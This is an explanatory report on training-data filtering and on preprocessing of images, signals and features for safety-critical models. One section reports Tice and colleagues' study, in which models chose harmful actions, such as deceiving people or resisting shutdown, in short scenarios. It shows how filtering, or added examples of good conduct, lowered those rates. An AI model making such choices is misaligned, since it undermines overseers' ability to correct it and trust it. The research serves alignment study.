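*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied a similar method to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six classifiers, mostly on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole collection. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

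The team then had the small model scan everything and the large one check what it flagged. This slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. A developer should therefore test a filter first on hand-labelled samples of the real collection, and then by training a small model on the filtered text.

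The small classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it reduced the model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), which the team describes as a 33 percent reduction. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose, code and mathematics didn't fall significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. The effect was smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved, and the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with expert knowledge.

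### What happens when the missing subject is medicine

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data, as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, while trying to keep the biology text. Their results show how a filter that removes too much could affect a clinical assistant.

They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages inside them. For the same loss of medical ability, removing only the words and passages reduced performance in biology less. They also varied the filter's threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of the text. Stricter filters suppressed medical ability more but worsened performance in every subject.

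Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing to match the medical performance of a model trained without medical documents, and less than one seven-thousandth to match one trained without medical passages. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend when they removed viral proteins, but further training on the missing data restored the lost ability. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

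The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, yet they still answered health questions. Some answers were obvious nonsense, but others were fluent and wrong, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A patient might believe such an answer, so a developer that removes a subject from the training text should also train the model to decline questions about it.

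Refusal training worked well for models trained without medical passages. They declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents, however, declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn when a model only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them decline one and answer the other.

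### Removing examples of bad behaviour

The case for filtering is weaker when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. They used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, which eliminated 9.3 percent of the main pretraining documents, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios.

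On scenarios based on articles about AI risk, filtering reduced harmful choices from 45 to 31 percent. When the researchers instead kept all the original text and added artificial documents about AI systems that behave well, equal to about 1 percent of the total, the rate fell to 9 percent. They had written these documents around the same scenarios, so a second set of scenarios, for which they wrote no documents, is a fairer test. On that set, filtering reduced the rate from 40 to 22 percent, and the added documents reduced it to 6 percent.

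The advantage lasted through later training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered one. The added examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 0.49 to 0.45, while filtering lowered it only to 0.48. Tice and colleagues suggest that the added documents worked better because many describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered training text contained almost nothing about such decisions. Choosing between two written options is a limited test that doesn't show how a model would act when it controls real tools.

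In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added offensive text on purpose. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried to make the models less offensive. The table shows an automated tool's ratings of how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

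| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10 percent from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal numbers away from a pattern associated with toxic text as the model writes. Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. Strong steering noticeably worsened the models' general language ability, and it harmed the model trained on 4chan more than the one trained on clean text. Weak steering did little damage to the 4chan model, yet left it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering.

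The best share of toxic text was about 10 percent for most corrections, and larger shares usually made the corrected models somewhat more toxic again. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment. The results don't support leaving toxic text in the training data of a model that won't be corrected, because the added posts made the writing of uncorrected models worse.

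O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why filtering suppresses knowledge of biology better than it suppresses bad behaviour. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model not trained on those documents is unlikely to infer it. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests removing hazardous technical detail while keeping some examples of bad conduct, preferably with text explaining what is wrong with them.

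### Later information and legitimate users

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web or read a user's documents, and developers still need safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

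A hospital can use the same result when filtering has removed medical knowledge that its staff need, by supplying current treatment guidelines with each question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could similarly give trusted users access to specialist databases. The documents help only if the system retrieves the right ones, so the hospital should test the whole system on rare conditions as well as common ones.

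Some users need the knowledge that a filter removes. Virologists use it to develop vaccines, and security engineers need to understand a software flaw to repair it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer would have to train a second model for these users, which is extremely expensive for the largest models.

The page describes an alternative in which training confines knowledge of each sensitive subject to a removable part of the model. The developer can delete that part from the public version and keep it for approved laboratories. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic had not used the method in any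 of its products. Both methods may fail if dangerous knowledge cannot be cleanly separated from general knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, and more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. It also warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. O'Brien argues that filtering isn't sufficient for models that anyone can download and modify, and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution for such models.

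## Rescaling, resampling and normalising signals and images

Text filters keep or discard whole documents, whereas preprocessing for images and sensor signals usually keeps every example but changes its numbers. Software rescales brightness, shrinks pictures and smooths heart traces. Counting records before and after won't reveal the damage, because a scan can stay in the data set while the tumour in it becomes harder to distinguish from the tissue around it.

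### Min-max and z-score normalisation

Normalisation puts measurements on a common scale. Many learning algorithms need it, because an input that runs into the thousands can otherwise swamp one that runs from 0 to 1. Min-max normalisation uses the smallest and largest values:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

Z-score normalisation uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ.

A single outlier can distort min-max normalisation. Suppose genuine readings run from 0 to 100 and a faulty sensor adds one reading of 1,000. Normalisation then squeezes all the genuine readings into the lowest tenth of the range. If software stores the result as an 8-bit image, which has 256 brightness levels, the genuine readings share about 26 of them. Each level covers about 4 units, so readings of 50 and 52 can become identical, and no later step can separate them.

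Z-scores suffer less but aren't immune, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation, as the recorded ages of 300 do in MIMIC-III.

EASA notes that a team can postpone normalisation until it has dealt with outliers. It also cautions that normalisation may distort the data and make learning harder, depending on how the data are distributed across the operating conditions. Some models, such as decision trees and random forests, don't need normalisation because they only compare each value with a threshold, so the scale makes no difference.

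A common compromise is to scale by the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, so that a few extreme values don't determine the range. If the software also clips values beyond those limits, it may lose small bright details such as calcium specks, which can be an early sign of breast cancer and may fill far less than 1 percent of a mammogram.

The choice of data used to compute the normalisation constants also matters. Normalising each example by its own mean removes its overall level. A patient whose heart rate stays near 140 beats per minute then looks much like one whose rate stays near 70, which removes the main evidence a model could use to detect a dangerously fast heart rate.

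### Window settings on CT scans

Brightness on a CT scan has a fixed meaning, measured in Hounsfield units (HU). Air is about −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone is above 1,000. Radiologists view a narrow part of this range at a time, which they call a window. A window with level L and width W converts each value to

x′ = (x − (L − W/2)) / W,

and turns anything below 0 black and anything above 1 white.

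Fresh blood in the head might measure 60 Hounsfield units (HU) on a CT scan, and the brain around it 35. If 256 brightness levels cover the scanner's full range of about 4,096 HU, blood and brain are less than two levels apart. If a brain window centred on 40 HU with a width of 80 spreads the same 256 levels over 0 to 80 HU, blood and brain are about 80 levels apart.

Yeo, Tahayori and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm*, trained a model to detect bleeding in the head. They used 21,744 studies from the United States, Canada and Brazil for training and 491 from India for testing. Giving the model three windows of each slice raised its score from 0.85 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of these was a wider window for bleeding just inside the skull, where dense blood can merge with white bone in the brain window. Only 13 of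 the test patients had an extradural haemorrhage, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer covering, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model detects that type.

A model can perform worse when CT images are windowed or normalised differently from those it trained on. In a study of 585 patients, *Application of artificial intelligence based on contrast-enhanced CT imaging*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether stomach cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. They preprocessed the images using a window with level 40 and width 350, followed by z-score normalisation. The finished model scored 0.973 on 118 test patients, but its score fell to between 0.878 and 0.939 with three other windows or with min-max normalisation.

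Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much performance a deployed model can lose if a hospital exports its scans with a different window, although the exact loss is uncertain because the cancer had spread in only 22 of the test patients. The experiment doesn't support their conclusion that the original settings are optimal, because they describe re-evaluating the finished network on the altered images, not training a new one for each setting. A network trained on another window might have done just as well with it.

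### Resizing and the distant stop sign

Take a camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. Its focal length in pixels is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide at 80 metres, the distance from which the detector in the earlier example has to work, is therefore

1,663 × 0.75 / 80 ≈ 16 pixels wide.

If engineers shrink the image to 640 pixels across, a stop sign 80 metres away is about 5 pixels wide, with barely one pixel for each letter of "STOP". The car has to come within about 27 metres before the sign is as wide as it was in the original image at 80 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 23 metres to stop, which leaves less than a third of a second to spare.

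Engineers shrink images because large ones take longer to process. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026), cutting the input from 224 to 80 pixels reduced the delay on a small device by 46.2 percent when measured with the deployed preprocessing. For a car, a better compromise may be to process both a shrunken view of the whole scene for nearby objects and a full-resolution crop of the road ahead for distant ones. The crop must be wide enough to include signs on bends.

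Changing an image's proportions can do more harm than shrinking it. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, applied a model trained on hospital ultrasound images to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The hospital images were landscape and the handheld ones were portrait. Resizing the handheld images to fit the model's format squashed each head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction.

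Across 18 patients, this direct resizing gave an average error in head circumference of 49.45 millimetres, large enough to make the measurement useless given an average circumference of 312 millimetres. When the software kept the proportions, found the head and then cropped around it, the error fell to 16.12 millimetres without any retraining of the model. Part of the remaining error came from using a hospital machine's measurement as the reference. Against a hand-drawn outline on the same handheld image, the error was 10.48 millimetres.

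Measurements like these also require the physical size of each pixel. Catarino, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of pre-processing techniques on deep learning breast image segmentation*, point out that converting medical files to PNG or JPEG loses this information. A de-identification tool that exports plain pictures to remove patient details can therefore leave a developer unable to tell a 5-millimetre lump from a 10-millimetre one.

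### Aliasing, smoothing and frequency filters

A signal sampled f times a second can only represent frequencies below f/2. Anything faster appears as a false slower frequency, an effect called aliasing.

Suppose a hospital records heart traces at 500 samples a second, and a developer keeps every fifth sample. The new rate is 100 samples a second, which can only represent frequencies below 50 hertz (cycles per second). Interference from American mains electricity, at 60 hertz, now appears at 100 − 60 = 40 hertz, among the frequencies of the heartbeat's sharp central spike. Interference at 95 hertz appears at 5 hertz, or 300 waves a minute, which is about the rate of atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. To prevent this, the developer should remove frequencies above 50 hertz before discarding any samples. Similarly, keeping every third pixel of an image can delete a thin cable, while averaging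 each block of pixels first leaves it faint but present.

Filters that remove unwanted frequencies can remove medical evidence too:

- A low-pass filter removes fast changes. It suppresses muscle noise in a heart trace, but it can also flatten the very brief pulses that show a patient has a pacemaker.
- A high-pass filter removes slow changes. It corrects the drift caused by breathing, but a cutoff as high as 0.5 hertz can distort the ST segment, the part of the trace that doctors check for signs of a heart attack.
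- A notch filter removes one narrow band, usually mains interference, along with any real signal at that frequency.

Smoothing, the simplest low-pass filter, replaces each sample with an average of its neighbours. In a recording of brain activity, an epileptic spike might last 50 milliseconds and reach 100 microvolts. If the spike is roughly triangular, averaging over 250 milliseconds lowers its peak to about 10 microvolts, which is easy to miss among normal brain waves. A team should base the averaging period on the shortest event the model has to detect, not on how tidy the trace looks.

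Filters for stored recordings often use samples from both before and after each moment, which a bedside monitor can't do without a delay. If a model learns to predict cardiac arrest from traces smoothed over 10 seconds in both directions, each training input contains information from the next 10 seconds. The model may score well on old recordings because the smoothed input already includes the start of the arrest, then fail on live patients. Either the training filter must use only past samples, or the deployed system must run with the same delay.

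### No preprocessing pipeline is best for every image

Dehbozorgi, Ryabchykov and Bocklitz (2026), in *Systematic investigation of pre-processing and feature extraction techniques in medical image analysis*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They used tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images of each. For each kind of image, they tried 1,240 combinations of brightness and contrast adjustment, smoothing, normalisation and network. They scored each combination by averaging the share of healthy images and the share of diseased images that the model classified correctly.

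| Images | Worst score and its preprocessing | Best score and its preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 74.9%: brightness adjustment, 5 × 5 median filter, division by the maximum | 96.95%: histogram equalisation, light Gaussian smoothing, no normalisation |
| Chest X-rays | 89.9%: histogram equalisation, 7 × 7 median filter, scaling to between −1 and 1 | 96.65%: contrast adjustment, light Gaussian smoothing, no normalisation |
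| Retinal scans | 82.4%: contrast adjustment, 7 × 7 median filter, no normalisation | 98.8%: brightness adjustment, no smoothing, min-max normalisation |

Histogram equalisation spreads an image's brightness values more evenly over the available range. It appears in the best pipeline for tissue slides and the worst pipeline for X-rays. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median value of the pixels in a square around it. All three of the worst pipelines use fairly large median filters, which is consistent with the general risk that smoothing removes small details.

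Dehbozorgi and colleagues found that no pipeline was universally best. They concluded that normalisation had the greatest effect and that skipping it often lowered scores, but two of their three best pipelines did not use it. The gaps in the table also overstate the effect of preprocessing, because the best and worst pipelines often used different networks as well.

Catarino and colleagues tested fewer steps but trained a new model for each. The models outlined tumours in mammograms from 1,152 patients, and breast tissue and blood vessels in MRI scans from 100. Z-scores and percentile limits consistently beat min-max normalisation, which did about as well as no normalisation. For mammograms, adding a black border to make each image square before shrinking it gave a Dice coefficient of 0.657, compared with 0.610 for stretching it into a square. Using a rectangular format without a border gave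 only 0.466, so distortion alone can't explain the differences.

Smaller images generally gave better scores in this study, which seems to contradict the stop-sign example, but the researchers calculated those scores on the resized images. If shrinking erases a tiny tumour from both the image and the correct outline, the model's score doesn't drop when it misses that tumour. A team comparing image sizes should enlarge every predicted outline to the original image size before scoring it, and count missed tumours by their real diameter.

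Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2025), in *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, compared three normalisation methods on four collections of chest X-rays, with three networks. Their adaptive method crops each image to the lungs and adjusts its brightness and contrast to fixed targets. They report a statistically significant advantage over z-scores, but their table of F1 scores is less favourable. The adaptive method beat z-scores in 2 of the 12 pairings of collection and network, tied in 6 and lost in 4. The researchers trained and tested each model within a single collection, so the experiment didn't measure how well a model transfers to a new hospital. They also warn that cropping limits chosen for adults may cut off the tops of children's lungs.

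### Harmonising scanners without erasing patients

Two scanners can give different values for the same tissue. Harmonisation is meant to remove such differences, often by shifting and stretching each site's measurements until they have the same mean and spread. This is only safe if the patients at each site are alike.

Suppose a measurement averages 40 in healthy people and 80 in people with a disease, and the scanners at two sites measure it identically. At a cancer centre where half the patients have the disease, the average is 60. At a general clinic where a tenth have it, the average is 44. If software subtracts each site's average to correct for scanner differences, a typical patient with the disease has a value of 20 at the cancer centre and 36 at the clinic. This creates a 16-unit difference between equally sick patients, because the gap between the site averages came from disease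 rates, not the scanners.

Adjusting each image separately carries a similar risk. The adaptive method for chest X-rays gives every image the same average brightness, using a target taken from normal X-rays. Pneumonia and fluid make lungs whiter, so when both lungs are badly affected, the adjustment darkens the whole image and removes part of the evidence of disease.

Statistical methods can preserve the difference between sick and healthy patients by accounting for diagnosis when they estimate the scanner effect. The team must then fix the correction in advance, since the model is supposed to find a new patient's diagnosis. Scanning the same volunteers, or the same test object, on both machines measures the scanner effect more directly. De-identification can rule out any of these methods if it removes the hospital and scanner model from the files, so a team that plans to harmonise should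 ask to keep a code for each scanner.

Even a correction with a sound physical basis can worsen the segmentation of small structures. Catarino and colleagues resampled their MRI scans so that each three-dimensional pixel covered the same volume of tissue. The Dice coefficient for the dense glandular tissue hardly changed, but for blood vessels it fell from 0.346 to 0.324. Resampling blends neighbouring values, which can obscure vessels only a few pixels wide.

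### Constants calculated from test data

The mean, standard deviation and percentile limits used in normalisation are part of the model, like the parameters it learns in training. Developers should calculate them from the training data, store them, and apply them unchanged in verification and deployment. Calculating them from all the data leaks information about the test patients into development.

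Using test data to compute the normalisation mean barely changes it when there are thousands of similar patients, but it can matter a great deal when the test data come from somewhere new. Suppose a blood measurement in the training hospital has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the model raises an alarm above 130, which is a z-score of 1.5. If the values follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of patients trigger the alarm. A second hospital's machine reads 30 units too high. If the developers normalise the second hospital's test data with that hospital's own mean, the alarm rate is still about 7 percent and the test doesn't reveal the fault. But if the deployed system uses the stored constants from the training hospital, half of the second hospital's patients will trigger the alarm.

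Using each hospital's own normalisation constants is legitimate if the deployed system will do so too. Each hospital then has to collect enough data to calculate its constants before anyone relies on the model, and check that its patients are similar to those in the training data.

Catarino and colleagues separated the patients before any processing and took their standard pixel size from the training patients alone. Zhang and colleagues write that they applied z-scores "across the entire dataset", so it is unclear whether the test patients contributed to the constants. Test information can also leak through the choice of settings. Dehbozorgi and colleagues chose one setting of each classifier, from up to 100 options, by its score on the test images and then reported that score, which makes all their results somewhat optimistic. A team that wants to compare many pipelines needs a separate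 validation set for choosing among them, so that it can use the verification data only once, on the chosen pipeline.

### Different processing in training and deployment

Two programs can carry out the same step and produce different numbers. JPEG decoders produce slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster approximation. *SysNoise*, the study of such differences mentioned earlier, also measured which models they affect most. When only the resizing method changed, a standard network called ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points of accuracy on average and 1.7 at worst, while a network small enough for a microcontroller lost 4.0 on average and 9.3 at worst. This is a safety concern because cheap devices are the most likely to use both a small network and unusual image software.

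If a team can't control the deployed software, it can vary the processing during training. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method was 76.6 percent accurate when tested with the same method, but only 72.1 percent accurate with another. Picking the resizing method at random throughout training kept accuracy between 75.8 and 76.4 percent for all six methods tested. General-purpose ways of making models robust, such as training on deliberately corrupted images, helped much less reliably.

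Running the same code in both places is still the best remedy for these differences, but it can't correct changes that happen before the code receives the data. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14 to 17 percent of images were classified differently on different phone models, partly because of compression and the phones' built-in image processing. The same problem affects sound when a device's hardware cuts off loud peaks.

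A team can check for both kinds of mismatch with a few hundred reference inputs. To find differences in code, it can run the same stored files through the training software and the deployed device, then compare the numbers that reach the model. Finding differences between sensors requires a second test, in which the deployed camera and the one that collected the training data record the same scenes. In both tests, the team should count changed decisions as well as changed pixels, because a difference too small to see can push a borderline tumour's score below the detection threshold.

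### Public data that someone has already processed

Developers who download a public data set may not know how it was processed before publication. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* that this processing can make a method look much better than it is. They studied software that shortens MRI scans by reconstructing a full image from fewer measurements.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly patterns ranging from coarse to fine are present in the body, and a computer turns these measurements into an image. Raw measurements are scarce, so researchers often download finished images and calculate artificial measurements from them. They then discard most of these measurements and test whether their software can restore the image.

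Many scanners enlarge their images by surrounding the real measurements with zeros. The real information therefore sits in the centre of the artificial measurements, where researchers usually keep more measurements than at the edges. With twofold enlargement, a test described as using 17 percent of the measurements used 24 or 38 percent of the real ones, depending on the sampling pattern, which made the software's task easier than reported.

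Shimron and colleagues tested how enlarging and JPEG-compressing raw knee scans affected the measured reconstruction error. Twofold enlargement made the error look 26 to 42 percent lower for three kinds of software. JPEG compression also lowered the apparent error, even though high compression settings made the images visibly worse. The error measure did not reflect this because it compared each result with a reference image compressed in the same way.

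When the team trained a neural network on enlarged data and then used it on unprocessed data, as a hospital would, its performance fell by up to 47 percent. Some images lost fine details of the meniscus, the cartilage in the knee that surgeons often need to examine. A later review, *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, repeats the warning and notes that raw measurements are scarce because MRI scans are expensive and slow.

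The same data might be adequate for a model that finds tumours in finished images, because that model will receive images enlarged by the same scanners. The processing does harm when the developer's task starts from less processed data than the published data. Shimron and colleagues advise developers to check the measurements for the empty border that enlargement leaves, crop out any they find, and estimate how far performance would fall on unprocessed data. They also ask those who publish data to describe every processing step.

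## Reducing the number of features

Dimensionality reduction, unlike normalisation, describes each example with fewer numbers than the sensors recorded, by combining measurements or discarding some. Developers usually choose the combinations that preserve most of the variation in the data, or the measurements that predict best on average. A rare fault may contribute little to the overall variation or to average predictive performance.

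### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common method. It replaces the original measurements with weighted sums of them, called principal components:

1. Subtract each measurement's mean, so that the data centre on zero.
2. Find the direction in which the data have the greatest variance. This is the first component.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat.
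4. Keep the first k components and discard the rest.

Let x be a centred record and W a matrix whose columns are k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The components are Wᵀx, and WWᵀx is the record that PCA reconstructs from them. PCA chooses the W that minimises the total reconstruction error,

sum over all records of ‖x − WWᵀx‖²,

which also maximises the variance kept. The formula contains no labels and no costs, so it gives no priority to a direction that distinguishes a safe state from a dangerous one.

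The result depends on the units of measurement. The variance of a length is a million times larger in millimetres than in metres, so developers usually rescale every measurement to have the same variance first. They should calculate the means and directions from the training data alone, as with normalisation constants.

Developers often choose how many principal components to keep by the share of variance they preserve, such as 95 or 99 percent. *Predicting wildfires in Algerian forests using machine learning models* describes this practice and gives reduced computation as a reason to use PCA before training a classifier.

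### How a warning signal disappears

Suppose two sensors measure the same oil pressure, and their readings a and b normally rise and fall together. The first principal component is (a + b)/√2, with a variance of 100. The second is their disagreement, (a − b)/√2, with a variance of 0.01. Keeping only the first preserves 99.99 percent of the variance but discards the disagreement, which is the clearest sign that a sensor is failing.

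Including faults in the training data hardly helps. A fault that shifts a reading by s in a share p of the records adds

p(1 − p)s²

to that reading's variance. If one sensor reads 10 units too high in 1 record per 1,000, the addition is 0.001 × 0.999 × 100, or about 0.1. The first component still holds 99.94 percent of the total.

During such a fault, the disagreement shifts by 7.1, which is 71 times its normal standard deviation of 0.1. The first component also shifts by 7.1, but its standard deviation is 10, so the fault looks like an ordinary change in pressure.

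Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, gave four examples, three from published work, in which low-variance components were as important as high-variance ones. SAS's *Should you use principal component regression?* (2017) quotes his view that such examples may be "rather common in practice". But *On principal components and regression* notes that the outcome is often highly correlated with the highest-variance components, although there seems to be no logical reason why it should be. PCA therefore often works well, so it is easy to trust it even when it doesn't.

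Low-variance components that are of little use for classification can still help detect anomalies. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier was 94.1 percent accurate using the first 9 of an image network's 512 components, and 20.5 percent accurate using the other 503. But abnormal inputs varied more than normal ones even along the low-variance components, which helped to detect them. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) reports a similar result for defects in manufactured products. Keeping only the high-variance components reduced false alarms but made defect detection worse overall.

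### The Risk Shadow result

Tembine (2026) proves an extreme case of this loss in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*. If all the components are statistically independent and the label depends only on the discarded ones, the retained components contain no information about the label, however much variance they preserve. No classifier using only the retained components can then do better than one that gives every input the same answer, like the earlier model that always predicts "no tumour".

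The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which Tembine describes as the worst case. Real hazards seldom meet them fully. A failing bearing can change vibration, temperature and noise together, so the retained components may still contain a perhaps faint trace of the failure.

The paper's figure of an 890 percent increase in risk comes from assumed costs. Tembine sets the cost of a false alarm for the critical class at 100 and the highest cost of confusing two other classes at 10. Those other classes make up 99 percent of cases, so the increase is (100 × 0.99)/10 − 1 = 8.9. If the cost of a false alarm were halved, the increase would be 395 percent.

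Tembine also ran a simulation with 10,000 records, 20 measurements and a hazard in 1 percent of records. Five principal components kept 95.2 percent of the variance, but a classifier using them scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. Tembine's alternative, exp2PCA, fits the components and the classifier together to reduce the loss from the worst errors. It kept only 41.6 percent of the variance but scored 0.99. The PCA classifier still had the higher overall accuracy, 99.0 percent compared with 98.4 percent, so a team comparing only accuracy would have picked it.

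At least one of the simulation's results is impossible. The paper reports that exp2PCA's components held 0.89 nats of information about the label, but a label that is positive 1 percent of the time contains only 0.056 nats.

The paper also wrongly concludes from a worked example that the best classifier must ignore the rare case. In the example, ordinary cases lie at −10 and 10 on the retained component and the rare case lies at 0, so a rule that flags everything between −5 and 5 would find the rare case every time.

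On ten public data sets, classifiers scored higher with exp2PCA than with PCA, for example 0.91 against 0.62 for credit card fraud and 0.86 against 0.53 for sheet breaks at a paper mill. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on all the original measurements, so it's unclear how much of each gap is due to information that PCA discarded. The publishers of the fraud data had already replaced most of the original measurements with principal components, for confidentiality, before releasing the data.

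exp2PCA needs labelled examples of the hazard, which may be scarce. The network-security data contain only 11 records of one attack and 36 of another, and directions fitted to so few records may not help to detect the next attack. The theorem is a good reason to test PCA on hazardous cases, but the experiments are weak evidence of how often it fails in real systems.

### When PCA preserves one group better than another

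Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, applied PCA to photographs of faces, each 42 by 42 pixels. With 20 components, the average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and the gap was as large as 10 percent of the total error. A gap remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance overall, and these may describe one group's faces better than the other's even when the groups are the same size.

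Their remedy, fair PCA, first finds the lowest error possible for each group if it had its own k directions. A group's loss is the additional error it suffers when both groups share the same directions. Fair PCA minimises

max(loss of A / number in A, loss of B / number in B).

Comparing losses instead of errors matters when one group's data are inherently harder to compress, because equalising the errors could then make the representation of the other group's data less accurate without helping anyone. The best solution gives both groups the same average loss. In the face data, this solution reduced the loss for women and increased it for men.

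The original algorithm sometimes needed one extra component. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2020) later proved that two groups need no extra components under a closely related definition of fairness, which maximises the variance kept for the worse-served group. For ten groups, its method needs at most three extra components. *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition* (Pelegrina and Duarte, 2022) offers a simpler method that searches for a single weight. One version rejects any solution that gives either group a higher error than the worse-served group had under ordinary PCA.

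PCA can also be unstable. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example of two groups that vary in different directions by nearly the same amount. A new sample from the same population can change which direction PCA keeps, and therefore which group it represents poorly. A team that refits PCA on new data should repeat its safety tests even if it has changed nothing else.

Fair PCA needs a label for each person's group, which de-identification may have removed. It also balances reconstruction errors between the groups rather than miss rates. A small tumour adds little to the reconstruction error, so it could disappear from both groups' scans while the groups' errors stay equal.

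### Dropping measurements and losing redundancy

Feature selection keeps some of the original measurements and drops the others. The remaining inputs still have a physical meaning, which makes it easier to document how the data become features, as EASA's DM-05 requires.

One common filter removes columns that hardly vary, for example those with the same value in more than 99 percent of records. If 1 patient in 500 has a certain implant, the column recording it has the same value for 99.8 percent of patients, so this filter would delete the column even if the implant makes a treatment dangerous. Other filters rank each measurement by how well it predicts the outcome on its own. They can miss a measurement that matters only in combination with another, such as kidney failure in patients taking a particular drug.

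Developers also often drop one of any two measurements whose correlation exceeds a limit such as 0.95. The correlation between the two oil-pressure sensors is 0.9998, so this filter would remove one of them. Accuracy on ordinary data would barely change, but if the remaining sensor failed, the model would have nothing to compare it with.

Before dropping one of two correlated measurements, a team should check whether they can fail separately. If a temperature from a single sensor is stored in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the team can safely drop one column. If the readings come from separate sensors, the team can keep both, or keep one and the difference between them. It should also simulate the failure of each sensor during training and testing, because a model that receives both readings may still rely on only one.

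### When learned compression has the same problem

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from it. Developers can train another model on the compressed lists. If the autoencoder's only goal is a low squared reconstruction error, it has much the same weakness as PCA. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) explains that a linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, gives the PCA solution, and finds that deeper ones also learn the high-variance directions first.

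The directions that hold the most pixel variance can be poor for recognising objects. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, a classifier was 45 percent accurate when it received only the top directions, which held 90 percent of the variance, and 55 percent accurate when it received only the bottom directions, which held 20 percent. This mismatch was smaller for images without backgrounds and larger for detailed images and finer categories, so street scenes are likely to be affected.

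A convincing reconstruction is weak evidence that the compressed data are safe to use. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-category task ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent. Training autoencoders to fill in hidden parts of an image can help, but Balestriero and LeCun found that the benefit depended on the data and on the shape and size of the hidden parts.

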